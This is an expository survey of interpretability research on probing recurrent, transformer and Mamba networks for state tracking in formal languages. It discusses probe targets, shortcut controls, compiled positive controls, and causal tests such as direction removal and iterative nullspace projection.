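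Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested which states a trained model treats as the same. They gave every true state a random label of 0 or 1, adapted the model to a small sample of these labels, and recorded its predictions for other inputs. They repeated this with many random labellings. A model that generalises by state should consistently predict the same label for two inputs in the same state, and often predict different labels for inputs in different states. On Othello and a task about moving along a line of positions, the models tended to group inputs by their legal next moves instead of by their full state.

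This test depends only on which inputs share a state, while a probe's score can also depend on how the researcher describes the state. Vafa and colleagues cite earlier work in which probes of Othello networks gave different results when the labels described each square relative to the player to move instead of as black or white. Anyone who knows whose turn it is can convert one description into the other.

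### Two ways to calculate the same sum

Hupkes and colleagues' experiment on nested sums shows why a researcher might choose labels with unnecessary distinctions. They compared the running total of the whole expression with the value of the current bracket. The idea of equivalent prefixes also applies here if we replace "both accepted" with "the same answer".

The prefixes `(5 − (2` and `(4 − (1` both have a running total of 3, and any number added inside the inner bracket is subtracted from that total. Every continuation therefore gives the same answer for both. For instance, completing either one with `+ 1))` gives 2. The value of the current bracket is 2 in the first prefix and 1 in the second, but this difference never affects the answer.

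The network's hidden vector matched the running total much better than the bracket values, which suggests that the network mostly didn't keep the bracket values separate. A network that calculated each bracket separately could also get every answer right, so a poor match with the bracket values doesn't show whether the network has the information it needs. The comparison is useful for testing which method the network uses.

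Besides the running total, the network must track whether to add or subtract the next number. Hupkes and colleagues trained a separate linear classifier to predict this sign. Its accuracy was between 0.98 and 1.0 for expressions with up to five numbers and 0.93 for those with nine. They also plotted the predicted running totals symbol by symbol, which revealed a pattern that an average score would not have shown. The true total often stays constant for several symbols and then jumps, but the predicted total changed at every symbol. They concluded that the network integrates information more gradually than their written strategy does.

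### Coarser states in recurrent networks

In *Representing Formal Languages*, Michalenko, Shah and colleagues (2019) used minimal automata as probe targets on a much larger scale. They generated about 500 regular languages, the languages that finite automata can recognise, with minimal automata of up to 14 states. For each language, they trained a recurrent network on 1,000 strings, half of them in the language. They then trained decoders to predict the automaton's state from the network's hidden vector.

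Accuracy was generally not very high and fell as the number of states increased. Nonlinear decoders did no better than linear ones, so a nonlinear encoding was probably not the reason for the low accuracy. Michalenko and colleagues suspected that the networks had merged some states. To find which ones, they repeatedly merged whichever pair of states raised the decoder's accuracy most. Having fewer labels makes any prediction easier, so they compared the results with random merges. The chosen merges raised accuracy more, and a few were usually enough to reach 90%.

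They also measured what they call transitional accuracy. They decoded the state at one step, applied the automaton's transition for the next symbol, and checked whether the result matched the state decoded at the next step. A decoder can label many individual positions correctly and still fail this test if its errors break the sequence of transitions. They again found that a few merges were enough for high accuracy.

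A minimal automaton has no redundant states, so merging any two of its states loses a distinction needed to classify some strings correctly. In a language of simple email addresses, the first two states to merge both read runs of letters from *a* to *d*, but in different parts of the address. A network that could not tell these parts apart would misclassify some strings.

The network may never have seen such strings in training, though. Michalenko and colleagues made the rejected examples by swapping or shuffling the characters of accepted strings, so no rejected address lacked an @ sign. The network may have learned only the distinctions that mattered in its data. In a language of dates, most of the merged states occur at the same position in the string. A probe may be able to read position from an untrained recurrent network too, and Michalenko and colleagues compared their merges with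 random merges but not with untrained networks.

### Depth and stack contents

In a Dyck language with several bracket types, two prefixes are equivalent only if they leave the same stack. The minimal state is therefore the whole stack, and stack depth is a coarser label.

Bhattamishra, Ahuja and Goyal (2020), in *On the Practical Ability of Recurrent Neural Networks to Recognize Hierarchical Languages*, studied both targets with LSTMs trained to predict which brackets could come next. For depth, they trained a probe with one hidden layer of 32 units on the cell state, the vector an LSTM uses to carry information from step to step. The probe reached 100% accuracy, where a string counted as correct only if the probe predicted the right depth at every step.

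For the stack's contents, they attached ten linear classifiers to the LSTM's output, one for each of the top ten places in the stack. Each classifier predicted a round bracket, a square bracket or an empty place. They trained these classifiers together with the LSTM, using the loss

L = L_next + (1/20) L_stack

where L_next is the loss for predicting the next bracket and L_stack is the average loss of the ten classifiers. Training used strings of at most 50 symbols, but the classifiers could also recover the stack's elements in strings of 52 to 150 symbols when the depth stayed within ten.

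The two experiments support different conclusions. The depth probe read a frozen network, so it shows that depth was readable after training on brackets alone. In the other experiment, training on the stack labels changed the LSTM's own weights, so that experiment is closer to a supervised capacity test. It shows that an LSTM can store the stack in a linearly readable form, but not that learning to predict brackets would have been enough to produce that form.

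### Matching the probe to the target

| Target | Typical probe | Simplest baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Discrete state | One classifier with a label for each state | The most frequent state |
| Counter | Regression, or a classifier with a label for each value | The average value, or the most frequent one |
| Stack elements | A classifier for each place, with an extra label for "empty" | The most frequent label at that place |

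Automaton states usually have no natural order, so a regression on state numbers would depend on an arbitrary labeling. Remainders modulo *k* are numbers, but classification still suits them better because 0 follows *k* − 1, and an ordinary regression treats these two values as far apart.

A classifier trained to predict depth or a running total ignores the size of its errors, so predicting 9 instead of 10 counts as badly as predicting 1. It also cannot predict a value that never occurred in its training data. Regression avoids both problems, but correlation alone can be a misleading score. A probe whose predictions are always one too high has a perfect correlation with the true depth and an accuracy of zero, so it makes sense to round the predictions and report exact accuracy as well.

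A single classifier for the whole stack quickly becomes impractical. With two bracket types and a maximum depth of ten, there are 2,047 possible stacks, many of them rare. Separate classifiers for each position need far fewer labels, but their average accuracy can overstate how well they recover the whole stack. If each of ten classifiers is right 95% of the time and their errors are independent, all ten are right only 60% of the time. Deep positions are also usually empty, so a classifier that always predicts "empty" has high accuracy there. Bhattamishra and colleagues therefore also reported results for each position using only the strings deep enough to fill it.

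### Choosing targets for language models

More recent studies probe the same network for several targets to work out how it tracks a state. Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, fine-tuned language models to follow the order of three or five objects through sequences of 100 rearrangements. They trained linear probes at each layer to predict the full order and its parity, which is whether producing that order takes an even or odd number of swaps.

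The trained models fell into two groups, even when runs differed only in the order of the training data. In one group, parity was readable in early layers, well before the full order. In the other, the full order gradually became readable in later layers, but parity was linearly readable only in the final layer or not at all. The second group generally performed better on longer sequences.

Merging labels can make a linear task harder, which is why a linear probe can read the order but not the parity, even though the order determines the parity. If four states lie at the corners of a square, a linear classifier can give each its own label, but it cannot separate one pair of opposite corners from the other. A researcher who merges states should therefore specify whether they merged the predictions of an existing probe, which can never lower its accuracy, or trained a new linear probe on the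 merged labels, which may do worse.

*Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (Tang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found a large difference in probe accuracy between two targets in CodeLlama-13B, a language model trained on code. The input described which objects were in seven boxes, then a series of changes, then the start of a sentence such as "Box 1 contains the". Linear probes at the last word predicted either where each object was or only whether it was in the box named in that sentence. Most of the 100 possible objects were absent from any given text, so the accuracies below cover only objects that the text mentioned.

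| Target | Accuracy | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Location of each object | Below 0.3 | 0.12 |
| Whether the object is in the named box | Nearly 0.9 | 0.5 |

Once the question names a box, the contents of the others no longer affect the answer, so the low score for all locations might only mean that the model had dropped that information. But Tang and colleagues also probed the model at the full stop before the question, when any box could still matter, and the results were no better. They concluded that the model gathers the relevant information when the question arrives, rather than updating a record of all the boxes as it reads. A transformer can do this because it can attend to all the earlier words, whereas a recurrent network has to carry everything it may need in its hidden vector. A low score for the full state at one position is therefore weaker evidence of missing information in a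 transformer than in a recurrent network.

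## How can shortcuts in the strings be ruled out?

A probe can predict even a well-chosen target for the wrong reason. In a bracket string, depth equals the number of opening brackets so far minus the number of closing ones. A probe can therefore easily read depth from any network that counts symbols, even if the network has learned nothing about which brackets match.

| | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | 6th |
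|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symbol | `(` | `[` | `]` | `(` | `)` | `)` |
| Opening brackets so far | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Closing brackets so far | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Depth | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

To compute the depth, a linear probe only has to give the count of opening brackets a weight of 1 and the count of closing brackets a weight of −1. An average works almost as well as a count. Suppose an attention head attends equally to all *t* symbols so far, and so computes the fraction *f* that are opening brackets. The depth is then *ft* − (1 − *f*)*t* = *t*(2*f* − 1), which at any given position is a linear function of *f*. In *Refit the Probe*, Jiang found something close to this in a four-layer transformer trained to predict depth. All four heads in its first layer spread their attention almost evenly over the string so far, with some preference for recent symbols, and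 a linear probe on that layer's output was about 99% accurate.

Two strings can have the same depth but different stacks, as `([` and `[(` do. Sharma and colleagues changed the type of one opening bracket in a string and reran their probes. At the point of the change, the top-of-stack probe always predicted the new bracket, while the depth probe's accuracy stayed the same.

The top of the stack has a shortcut of its own, however. Right after an opening bracket, it is simply the latest symbol.

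### Shuffling labels without losing their timing

Random labels for each type of symbol are a poor control for binary strings, because almost any probe can memorise two labels. Even a perfect parity probe would then have a selectivity of 1 − 1 = 0. That score would discredit the probe even if the network tracked parity perfectly.

Shuffling every label individually creates a different problem, because position alone can predict a label. For example, the two correctly nested strings of four round brackets are `(())`, with depths 1, 2, 1, 0, and `()()`, with depths 1, 0, 1, 0. If the strings are equally common, a classifier given only the position is always right at the first, third and fourth symbols and right half the time at the second, for an accuracy of 87.5%. Always predicting a depth of 1 is right 50% of the time. Shuffling the labels makes position useless for predicting them, so anyone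 who used this control for comparison would credit the network with everything that position reveals.

Jiang instead shuffled whole trajectories, so each string received the complete list of labels from another string. Every position keeps its usual mix of labels, and the labels still change realistically over time, but they no longer correspond to the symbols. On new strings, a probe can do no better than the position-conditional baseline, which is the accuracy of predicting the most frequent label at each position.

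The experiment covered parity, depth with two bracket types (Dyck-2), and S₃. In S₃, each symbol either swaps the first two of three objects or rotates all three, and the label is the resulting order. The control ranges in the table cover all tested layers and architectures, with ten shuffles across three training runs.

| Task | Possible labels | Position baseline | Control probes | Best real probes |
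|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | 2 | 0.500 | 0.498–0.502 | 1.00 |
| Dyck-2 depth | 11 | 0.242 | 0.242–0.243 | 1.00 |
| S₃ | 6 | 0.177 | 0.175–0.179 | 0.94 for the transformer, near 1 for the others |

For depth, the position baseline's accuracy is well above the 0.09 expected from uniform guessing. The control probes match this baseline almost exactly, so the real probes' accuracy does not come from position or memorised labels.

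This control cannot detect counting, though. A classifier that received only the numbers of opening and closing brackets would predict the real depths perfectly and fall to the baseline on the shuffled ones, as the probes did. Ruling out such a shortcut requires test strings on which it does not help.

### Same strings, different training

Jiang built such a test set for an experiment that changed only what the networks learned to predict. All the networks received the same Dyck-2 strings. One group learned to predict the type of bracket at the top of the stack, and another learned to predict only the stack's depth. Jiang then trained probes to decode the top bracket's type from both groups at the same positions. If the strings and the architecture were enough to make the bracket type decodable, the probes should succeed on both groups.

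The probes used only "query positions", where a closing bracket has just removed the top of the stack and exposed a bracket that opened at least eight symbols earlier. With two bracket types, chance is 0.50. A classifier that received only the current symbol scored 0.496, and one that received only the position scored 0.499. But a classifier that received the count of each symbol scored 0.755. Counts are informative because if three round brackets and one square bracket are still open, the top one is more likely to be round.

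To remove this advantage, the contrast set matches prefixes that have different answers but identical symbol counts and the same last four symbols. The following prefixes would form such a pair:

| Prefix | Top of the stack | Symbol counts | Last four symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| `([()()()()` | `[` | five `(`, one `[`, four `)` | `()()` |
| `[(()()()()` | `(` | five `(`, one `[`, four `)` | `()()` |

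A classifier that sees only the counts and the last four symbols must give both prefixes the same answer, so it gets exactly one of them right. Jiang confirmed that baselines using the counts, the last four symbols, or both scored exactly 0.500. The table gives the probes' balanced accuracy on the contrast set, averaged over four training runs. Mamba is the recurrent design introduced earlier, and the layers are numbered from 0.

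| Trained to predict | Architecture | Layer 0 | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top of the stack | Transformer | 0.530 | 0.728 | 0.961 | 1.000 |
| Top of the stack | Mamba | 0.573 | 0.630 | 0.804 | 1.000 |
| Exact depth | Transformer | 0.498 | 0.545 | 0.543 | 0.542 |
| Exact depth | Mamba | 0.500 | 0.504 | 0.503 | 0.496 |
| Depth in two classes | Transformer | 0.500 | 0.547 | 0.560 | 0.572 |
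| Depth in two classes | Mamba | 0.535 | 0.529 | 0.548 | 0.525 |

The scores of 1.000 at layer 3 are expected, because the networks in the first two rows have to output this answer there. Layer 2 is more informative, since the top of the stack was largely readable there from the networks that trained on it and barely readable from the others. The last two rows rule out the possibility that this difference came from predicting eleven depths rather than two bracket types. A nonlinear encoding is also an unlikely explanation, because probes with a hidden layer recovered no more information from the networks trained on two depth classes. The 0.961 is less certain than the other values, with a standard deviation of 0.058 across runs.

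One possible objection is that the first group of networks had labels at exactly the positions the probes tested. Jiang therefore trained another group to predict the next valid closing bracket, which gives the same information but is available wherever the stack is not empty. At layer 2, the probes scored 1.000 for the transformer and 0.855 for Mamba.

A network may keep information that its task doesn't require. In a related experiment, networks learned to sort four bracket types into two classes. Jiang had predicted that probes would recover the exact type with at most 0.30 accuracy, against a chance level of 0.25. The probes reached 0.59 on the transformer and 0.51 on Mamba. A network trained on a different target is a useful control, but its probe accuracy may therefore be well above chance.

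### When the difference disappeared

The contrast between stack contents and stack size did not reappear in pretrained language models with 1.4 billion parameters. In a first comparison, a top-of-stack probe was near chance for one run of Pythia, a transformer, and scored 0.81 for one run of Mamba, but the two runs had also reached different accuracies on their own task. Jiang then probed each model when it first reached a fixed task accuracy and again at the end of training. The probes scored 0.84 for Pythia and 0.85 for Mamba at the fixed accuracy, and 0.86 and 0.87 at the end of training, so the earlier difference came from how far training had progressed rather than from architecture.

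Pretraining may explain why the choice of target mattered so little here. Before any training on the bracket task, probes already predicted the top of the stack at query positions with an accuracy of 0.86 for Pythia and 0.84 for Mamba. Some of that accuracy may come from counting, since counts alone gave 0.755 at those positions in the smaller experiment. The four-layer results show what training on a target can add to a randomly initialized network, but they do not carry over to models pretrained on large amounts of text and code.

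### Comparing tasks and choosing layers

Chance normalisation puts tasks with different numbers of labels on one scale. It works like recovery, but with uniform guessing as the baseline:

normalised accuracy = (acc − *c*) / (1 − *c*)

where *c* is 1 divided by the number of labels. An accuracy of 0.60 becomes 0.20 for parity, 0.52 for S₃ and 0.56 for depth with eleven labels.

Jiang used this to check a difference between architectures. In the four-layer transformer, depth was readable from the first layer, with a normalised accuracy of 0.99, while Mamba started at 0.81 and an LSTM at 0.73. For parity, all three started near 0.1. At layer 2, the transformer averaged 0.66, Mamba 0.45 and the LSTM 0.20. The different numbers of labels therefore don't explain why depth becomes readable so much earlier than parity. The transformer's average for parity comes from four runs that ranged widely,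 from 0.27 to 0.95.

Uniform guessing is a weak baseline when some labels are much more common than others. On the depth task, a probe that used only the position would have an accuracy of 0.242 and a normalised accuracy of 0.17. The problem is worse in real Python code. Only 7 of the 16 possible depth labels occurred in 2,000 pieces of code, and overall accuracy differed from balanced accuracy by as much as 0.55. Using the position-conditional baseline as *c* would be stricter.

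Normalisation also doesn't correct for labels that are easy to guess locally. In base-4 arithmetic, the carry was readable almost from the start in both the transformer and Mamba, although Jiang had predicted that it would become readable late, as parity does. A classifier given only the current column of digits was right 87.6% of the time, close to the 87.5% expected when adding two random numbers. The digits in a column determine the carry unless they add up to 3, which happens in a quarter of cases, and guessing is right in half of those (0.75 + 0.125 = 0.875).

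Perfect scores make it hard to say which layer is best. On the depth task, every architecture scored exactly 1.000 at two to four consecutive layers. Software that looks for the highest score then picks one of them arbitrarily, and for Mamba it picked layer 2 in two training runs and layer 3 in the other two. Jiang removed the probe's direction at the chosen layer, so the intervention acted on different layers in different networks, which made its effect seem to vary between them. Jiang fixed this by using the shallowest layer within half a percentage point of the best score. This identifies where the property first becomes readable, but not whether that layer represents it better than later ones. A measure such as Voita and Titov's description length might still separate these layers, because it also reflects how many examples the probe needs.

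### A network whose program is known

The controls so far test whether a probe succeeds too easily, while a positive control checks that the probe can succeed at all by applying it to a network known to compute the property. *Emergent Stack Representations in Modeling Counter Languages Using Transformers* (Tiwari, Gupta and Hahn, 2025) includes a positive control in a study of stack depth.

They trained one-layer transformers to predict which symbols may come next in a string. One language, Dyck-1, had a single bracket type. The others, called Shuffle-2, Shuffle-4 and Shuffle-6, interleave several such strings, each with its own bracket type. Each type only has to balance separately, so `([)]` is valid in Shuffle-2, although an ordinary stack would reject it. One counter for each type is enough to check a string, and the "stack depth" that the probes predicted is the value of such a counter.

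The probes ranged from linear classifiers to six-layer networks. Even the linear probes had high accuracy, and accuracy with randomised labels was close to chance. For linear probes of the same design, *Causal Evidence of Stack Representations in Modeling Counter Languages Using Transformers* (Singh, 2026) reports selectivity of 48.8 percentage points with one bracket type, 68.7 with two, 83.6 with four and 85.8 with six.

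The probes did better on the more complicated languages. Tiwari and colleagues suggest that this is because each depth changes less often when there are more types of bracket. The depths also tend to be smaller, since a string of 50 symbols has 25 pairs of brackets, and with six types there are only about four pairs of each. Higher selectivity may therefore reflect easier labels rather than a better representation. Recovery would make the languages easier to compare.

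For the positive control, Tiwari and colleagues used Tracr, a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a transformer. Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023), in *Tracr*, describe how it works:

1. The programmer writes the algorithm in a language called RASP, in which every variable has one value at each position of the string.
2. Tracr works out which values each variable can take.
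3. It turns each operation on a single position into a feed-forward layer, and each operation that combines positions into an attention head.
4. It gives every variable its own dimensions of the activations, at right angles to all the others, and assembles the weights.

A program that computes the fraction of earlier symbols equal to *x* becomes a network with 14 dimensions. Twelve hold the input, one records whether the current symbol is *x*, and one holds the fraction.

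Tiwari and colleagues wrote a program that checks Dyck-1 strings and reports at each position whether the string so far is balanced, incomplete or invalid, then compiled it into a network. Their probes recovered the depth from this network, which shows that the method can find depth when a known algorithm uses it.

This test is easy to pass. *Tracr* describes evaluations on compiled models as "a minimum bar rather than a full validation of a technique". *InterpBench* (2024) points out that most of a compiled network's weights and activations are zero, and that it never stores several features in overlapping directions, which trained networks often do. A probe that works on the compiled network could still miss the same variable in a trained one.

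To make compiled networks more realistic, Lindner and colleagues trained a projection that squeezed a compiled sorting network into fewer dimensions. The network still sorted almost perfectly, but the original program no longer described it exactly, because the network apparently stored each symbol's destination as a single number instead of using a separate dimension for each possible destination. *InterpBench* instead trains transformers to follow a known algorithm while keeping their weights close to those of ordinary networks.

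A positive control also does not test for false positives. To do that, one could compile a program that does not need depth and check whether the probe finds depth anyway. It might well do so, because the program for the fraction of earlier *x*s computes the *f* in the formula for depth if it counts opening brackets instead.

Tiwari and colleagues did not report results for an untrained network, for a classifier that received only symbol counts, or for one that received only the position. The untrained network matters most because its attention may be fairly even before training, in which case a probe could read much of the depth from an average of the symbols. The classifier given symbol counts would be perfect by definition, since depth in these languages is a difference of two counts. The results therefore support the claim that the trained networks keep counts in a form a probe can read,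 but not that training put them there or that the networks have a stack in any stronger sense. Singh's control, too, only randomises the labels, so it leaves the same questions open.

### Changing what the symbols mean

A probe can also score highly if the network only keeps a list of the symbols it has read and the probe learns to compute the state from that list. Random labels are a poor test for this because they follow no rule that the probe could apply to the list, so the probe fails on them whether or not the network has computed the real state.

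Jin and Rinard (2023), in *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*, replaced random labels with labels from a different but equally orderly rule. They trained a transformer with 350 million parameters on programs that steer a robot around a grid. Each example contained five pairs of starting and final grids, followed by a program of 6 to 10 operations that turned one into the other, but never the states in between. After training, 92.4% of the programs the model wrote for new pairs of grids were correct.

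Probes then predicted the robot's position, its direction and whether it faced an obstacle after each operation. For the control, Jin and Rinard kept the programs and the activations but changed the meanings of the operations, ran the programs again and trained new probes on the resulting states. For example, if the robot faces north and the program is "turn right, move", it normally ends one square to the east. If left and right swap meanings, it ends one square to the west. A probe that works from a list of operations should learn either set of meanings equally well, but if the network has already computed the real states, the original meanings should be easier to learn.

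The table gives accuracy in percent for the current state, as a geometric mean over the three properties.

| Probe | Real meanings | Left and right swapped | All meanings changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 63.2 | 57.3 | 53.1 |
| One hidden layer | 79.1 | 76.7 | 66.7 |
| Two hidden layers | 82.3 | 80.6 | 76.1 |

Every probe scored highest with the real meanings, which is evidence that the network represents more than a list. But the most powerful probe scored 82.3% with the real meanings and still scored 76.1% when all the meanings changed, so most of the 82.3% is not evidence that the network computed the states.

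The control also exposed a false positive. At one point early in training, the model wrote the same program regardless of the grids. Probes scored well because they had little to learn, but they scored equally well with left and right swapped.

*Latent Causal Probing* (Jin and Rinard, 2024) later identified two flaws in this design. First, the model had seen the final grids, which follow from the real meanings, so its activations could contain hints that favoured the real rule. Second, the task may have been harder in the version with all meanings changed. The two operations that pick up or put down a marker normally don't move the robot, but in that version they turned it, so there was more to keep track of.

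The later paper gives conditions for a fair comparison. Let acc(*A*, *B*) be a probe's accuracy when the network trained on programs with meanings *A* and the probe's labels follow meanings *B*. If *M* is the real set of meanings and *M*′ the altered one, the conditions are

acc(*M*′, *M*′) ≥ acc(*M*, *M*) and acc(*M*, *M*′) ≥ acc(*M*′, *M*)

They require, roughly, that the altered rule is no harder than the real one. What we want to know is whether training on the real meanings made the real states more readable, so that acc(*M*, *M*) is higher than acc(*M*′, *M*). Measuring this directly would mean training a second language model. By the second condition, however,

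acc(*M*, *M*) − acc(*M*′, *M*) ≥ acc(*M*, *M*) − acc(*M*, *M*′)

The right-hand side needs only a second probe. If it is positive, the left-hand side must be positive too.

In the new experiments, Jin and Rinard used random programs, hid the final grid and exchanged only the meanings of "turn right", "turn left" and "move". By symmetry, neither version is harder than the other. Probes still scored higher for the real meanings than for the exchanged ones, but this advantage was not larger where the scores were higher. For states after 6 to 10 operations, which the training data had shown as final grids, probes with one and two hidden layers scored about 48% and 51%, and the advantage was 12 and 15 points. For states after fewer or more operations, they scored 52% and 58%, but the advantage was only 4 and 7 points.

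Swapping only left and right gave an advantage of about zero. The altered path is usually a mirror image of the real one, so a probe can easily convert one into the other. This result therefore doesn't show that the network failed to learn the states.

The same control suits automata. In the parity task, the symbols can swap roles, so that 0 flips the state and 1 leaves it unchanged. The two versions are equally hard on random strings, so a probe should do equally well on both if the network only stores the string. The new state is the parity of the 0s, which equals the parity of the 1s after an even number of symbols and is its opposite after an odd number. If a network stores the parity of the 1s and the position in separate units, a linear probe can read the original state but not the new one, because it cannot compute whether two units differ. A probe with a hidden layer could combine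 the units and read both states, and the control would then miss what the network had learned.

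## Does a readable state mean that the network uses it?

A probe can pass every control in the previous sections and still read a state that the rest of the network does not use. To test whether later layers use the state, researchers change the activations and measure the effect on the network's outputs.

### Removing the probe's direction

The usual test removes the direction that the probe reads. If *w* is the probe's weight vector, scaled to length 1, the researcher replaces each activation vector *h* with

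*h*′ = *h* − (*h* · *w*)*w*

and lets the network continue from *h*′. For example, if *h* = (2, 1) and *w* = (0.6, 0.8), then *h* · *w* = 2 and *h*′ = (0.8, −0.6). The product *h*′ · *w* is now 0, as it is for every other input, so the probe always gives the same answer. Researchers usually take a large loss of task accuracy as evidence that the network uses the property, and a loss near zero as evidence that it doesn't. They also remove random directions for comparison, because any change to the activations might do some damage.

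The result of changing a network's activations depends on how much of the network runs afterward. Singh removes the main direction of a depth probe from transformers trained on counter languages, but passes the changed activations only through the output layer. This tests whether the output layer uses that direction, but cannot detect whether an attention head used the depth earlier.

*Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) applied the test to networks that solve puzzles such as Sudoku. Linear probes could read many task variables, but removing the probes' directions did about as much damage as removing random ones, and far less than intervening on the whole hidden state. The paper concludes that a probe does not identify the directions the network depends on. The network may still need the variables, because they may be readable from the directions that remain.

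### What remains after the removal

In *Refit the Probe*, Jiang tested whether removing a direction from the activations erased the state by training a new probe on the changed activations. If the state had been erased, the new probe would do no better than chance. In the first layer of a transformer trained to predict bracket depth, probe accuracy was 1.000 both before and after the removal. In the last layer of a Mamba network trained on parity, it was 0.987 before and 0.988 after. Across 15 combinations of task and architecture, with four training runs each, removing one direction changed the accuracy by at most 0.02 in 58 of 60 cases. Accuracy also recovered with a new probe when Jiang removed all the directions the original probe used.

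Let *y* be 0 or 1, and suppose a network stores it in both of its two activations, so that *h* = (*y*, *y*). If the probe reads only the first copy, then *w* = (1, 0), and the removal leaves *h*′ = (0, *y*), which still contains *y*.

| | Original probe | New probe | Task accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Later layers use the first copy | Fails | Succeeds | Collapses |
| Later layers use the second copy | Fails | Succeeds | Unchanged |

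Both networks use *y*, and *y* is still fully readable in both, but the usual test gives opposite results for them. Jiang observed both patterns. Removing one direction reduced the task accuracy of networks trained on depth by up to about a third, and that of networks trained on parity or S₃ by at most 4.9%, although new probes could still read the state.

If the probe had weighted both copies equally, *w* would have been (1, 1)/√2 and the removal would have left (0, 0). But one copy is enough for a perfect score, so training may not produce such a probe. *When Does Syntax Mediate Neural Language Model Performance?* (2022) trained probes with dropout so that they could not always rely on a single copy and would be more likely to use them all. It found that question-answering models encoded syntax redundantly. Interventions with the dropout probes showed that the models used this syntactic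 information, which interventions with standard probes had failed to show.

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) reports the same problem in a language model. Removing a truth probe's direction left the property fully readable from the remaining directions, so the paper draws no conclusion from the removal's lack of effect on the model's behaviour.

The activations may also barely vary along the probe's direction. Before training a probe, researchers often rescale every activation to the same variance, which can lead the probe to give a large weight to an activation that is nearly constant. In a pretrained Mamba network that Jiang fine-tuned on parity, the activations varied no more along the probe's direction than along a random one. Removing that direction lowered the network's above-chance accuracy by 0.02%, which doesn't show whether the network needed parity.

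The most readable layer can differ from the one where removal does the most damage. Jiang also fine-tuned Mamba-130M to predict depth. A probe of its last layer was 99.0% accurate, but removing the probe's direction there eliminated only 0.7% of the accuracy above chance. The same operation four layers earlier eliminated 46%.

### Erasing everything a linear probe can read

A more thorough method already existed. *Null It Out* (2020) introduced iterative nullspace projection as a way to hide protected attributes in data. It works as follows:

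1. Train a linear probe on the activations.
2. Project out the direction or directions it uses.
3. Train a new probe on what is left and project out its directions too.
4. Repeat until a new probe does no better than chance.

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested which properties BERT needs to predict words by erasing one property at a time from its last layer and measuring how often the output layer still chose the right word. For comparison, they removed the same number of random directions. They also gave the network the true labels for the erased property and retrained its output layer. If this restores the accuracy, the missing property is enough to explain the drop.

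The table gives accuracies in percent. Word prediction was about 94% accurate before any removal, because BERT could see the word it had to predict.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Majority baseline | Directions removed | Word prediction after erasure | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency type | 76.0 | 11.4 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 89.5 | 13.2 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
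| Part of speech, 12 tags | 92.3 | 31.8 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Named entities | 93.5 | 86.1 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 59.3 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |

The probe could tell where phrases start, but erasing this information did not hurt word prediction at all. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT uses phrase boundaries in earlier layers. When they hid the word to be predicted, erasing phrase starts lowered accuracy by 0.8 points, still a very small effect, while random removal lowered it by 0.3. Across the six properties they tested, probe accuracy was almost unrelated to how much erasing the property hurt word prediction.

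The result for dependency types is much weaker evidence. BERT's vectors have only 768 dimensions, so removing 738 directions destroys nearly everything, whichever directions they are. In *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) repeated the experiment for the first three properties. For dependency types and the 45 tags, random removal did more damage than the targeted erasure.

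They then tried mean projection. For each label, this method removes the direction between the average activation with that label and the average without it. In the example of the two copies, the averages are (0, 0) and (1, 1), so one projection along (1, 1) removes both copies. For the 45 tags, mean projection reduced a new probe's accuracy to 16.7%, close to the majority baseline. Word prediction fell to 65.4%, compared with 93.9% after removing 45 random directions. BERT's output layer therefore relies on part-of-speech information, but much less than we would infer from the earlier fall to 12.3%. LEACE, a related method that provably removes everything a linear probe can read, led to similar conclusions.

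### What erasure costs a state-tracking network

Jiang applied iterative nullspace projection to networks trained on formal languages and erased directions at the first layer where the state became readable. If probes could still read the state after 100 of the layer's 128 directions were erased, Jiang stopped there. The loss is the share of above-chance accuracy that the network lost, so 1 means that it fell to chance. All values are averages over four training runs.

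| Task | Network | Directions removed | New probe's accuracy | Loss after erasure | Loss after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | Transformer | 96 | 0.656 | 0.945 | 0.001 |
| Parity | Mamba | 72 | 0.512 | 0.464 | 0.000 |
| Parity | Mamba-2 | 66 | 0.517 | 0.972 | 0.000 |
| Parity | LSTM | 100 | 0.859 | 0.965 | 0.000 |
| S₃ | Transformer | 96 | 0.194 | 0.968 | 0.039 |
| S₃ | Mamba | 97 | 0.222 | 0.974 | 0.010 |
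| Depth | Transformer | 100 | 0.314 | 0.932 | 0.586 |
| Depth | Mamba | 100 | 0.446 | 0.699 | 0.307 |
| Depth | LSTM | 100 | 0.422 | 0.857 | 0.631 |

Removing one direction had made parity and S₃ look almost irrelevant to these networks, but erasing many directions removed most of the networks' accuracy in nine of the ten combinations of these two tasks and five architectures. Erasing random directions barely reduced accuracy, even when it removed three quarters of the layer. A random projection weakens the distinction between even and odd but rarely eliminates it.

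Mamba-2 on parity is the clearest case, because after the erasure a new probe was near chance and the network lost nearly all of its performance. The LSTM's result is harder to interpret, because the network lost just as much but a new probe could still read parity with 86% accuracy. The loss shows that the LSTM depended on the removed directions, but not that it failed because parity was gone. Jiang raised this objection to removing a single direction, and it applies wherever the erasure is incomplete.

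One of the four Mamba runs on parity had the opposite result. Removing 23 directions reduced a new probe's accuracy to 0.514, but the network's accuracy did not fall. Parity must have survived in a form that linear probes miss. The directions were removed from the last of the network's four layers, so little computation remained to decode such a form, and the result is still unexplained. The losses in the four Mamba runs varied widely, with a standard deviation of 0.40. Jiang found a similar spread in other networks and does not treat the result as specific to Mamba.

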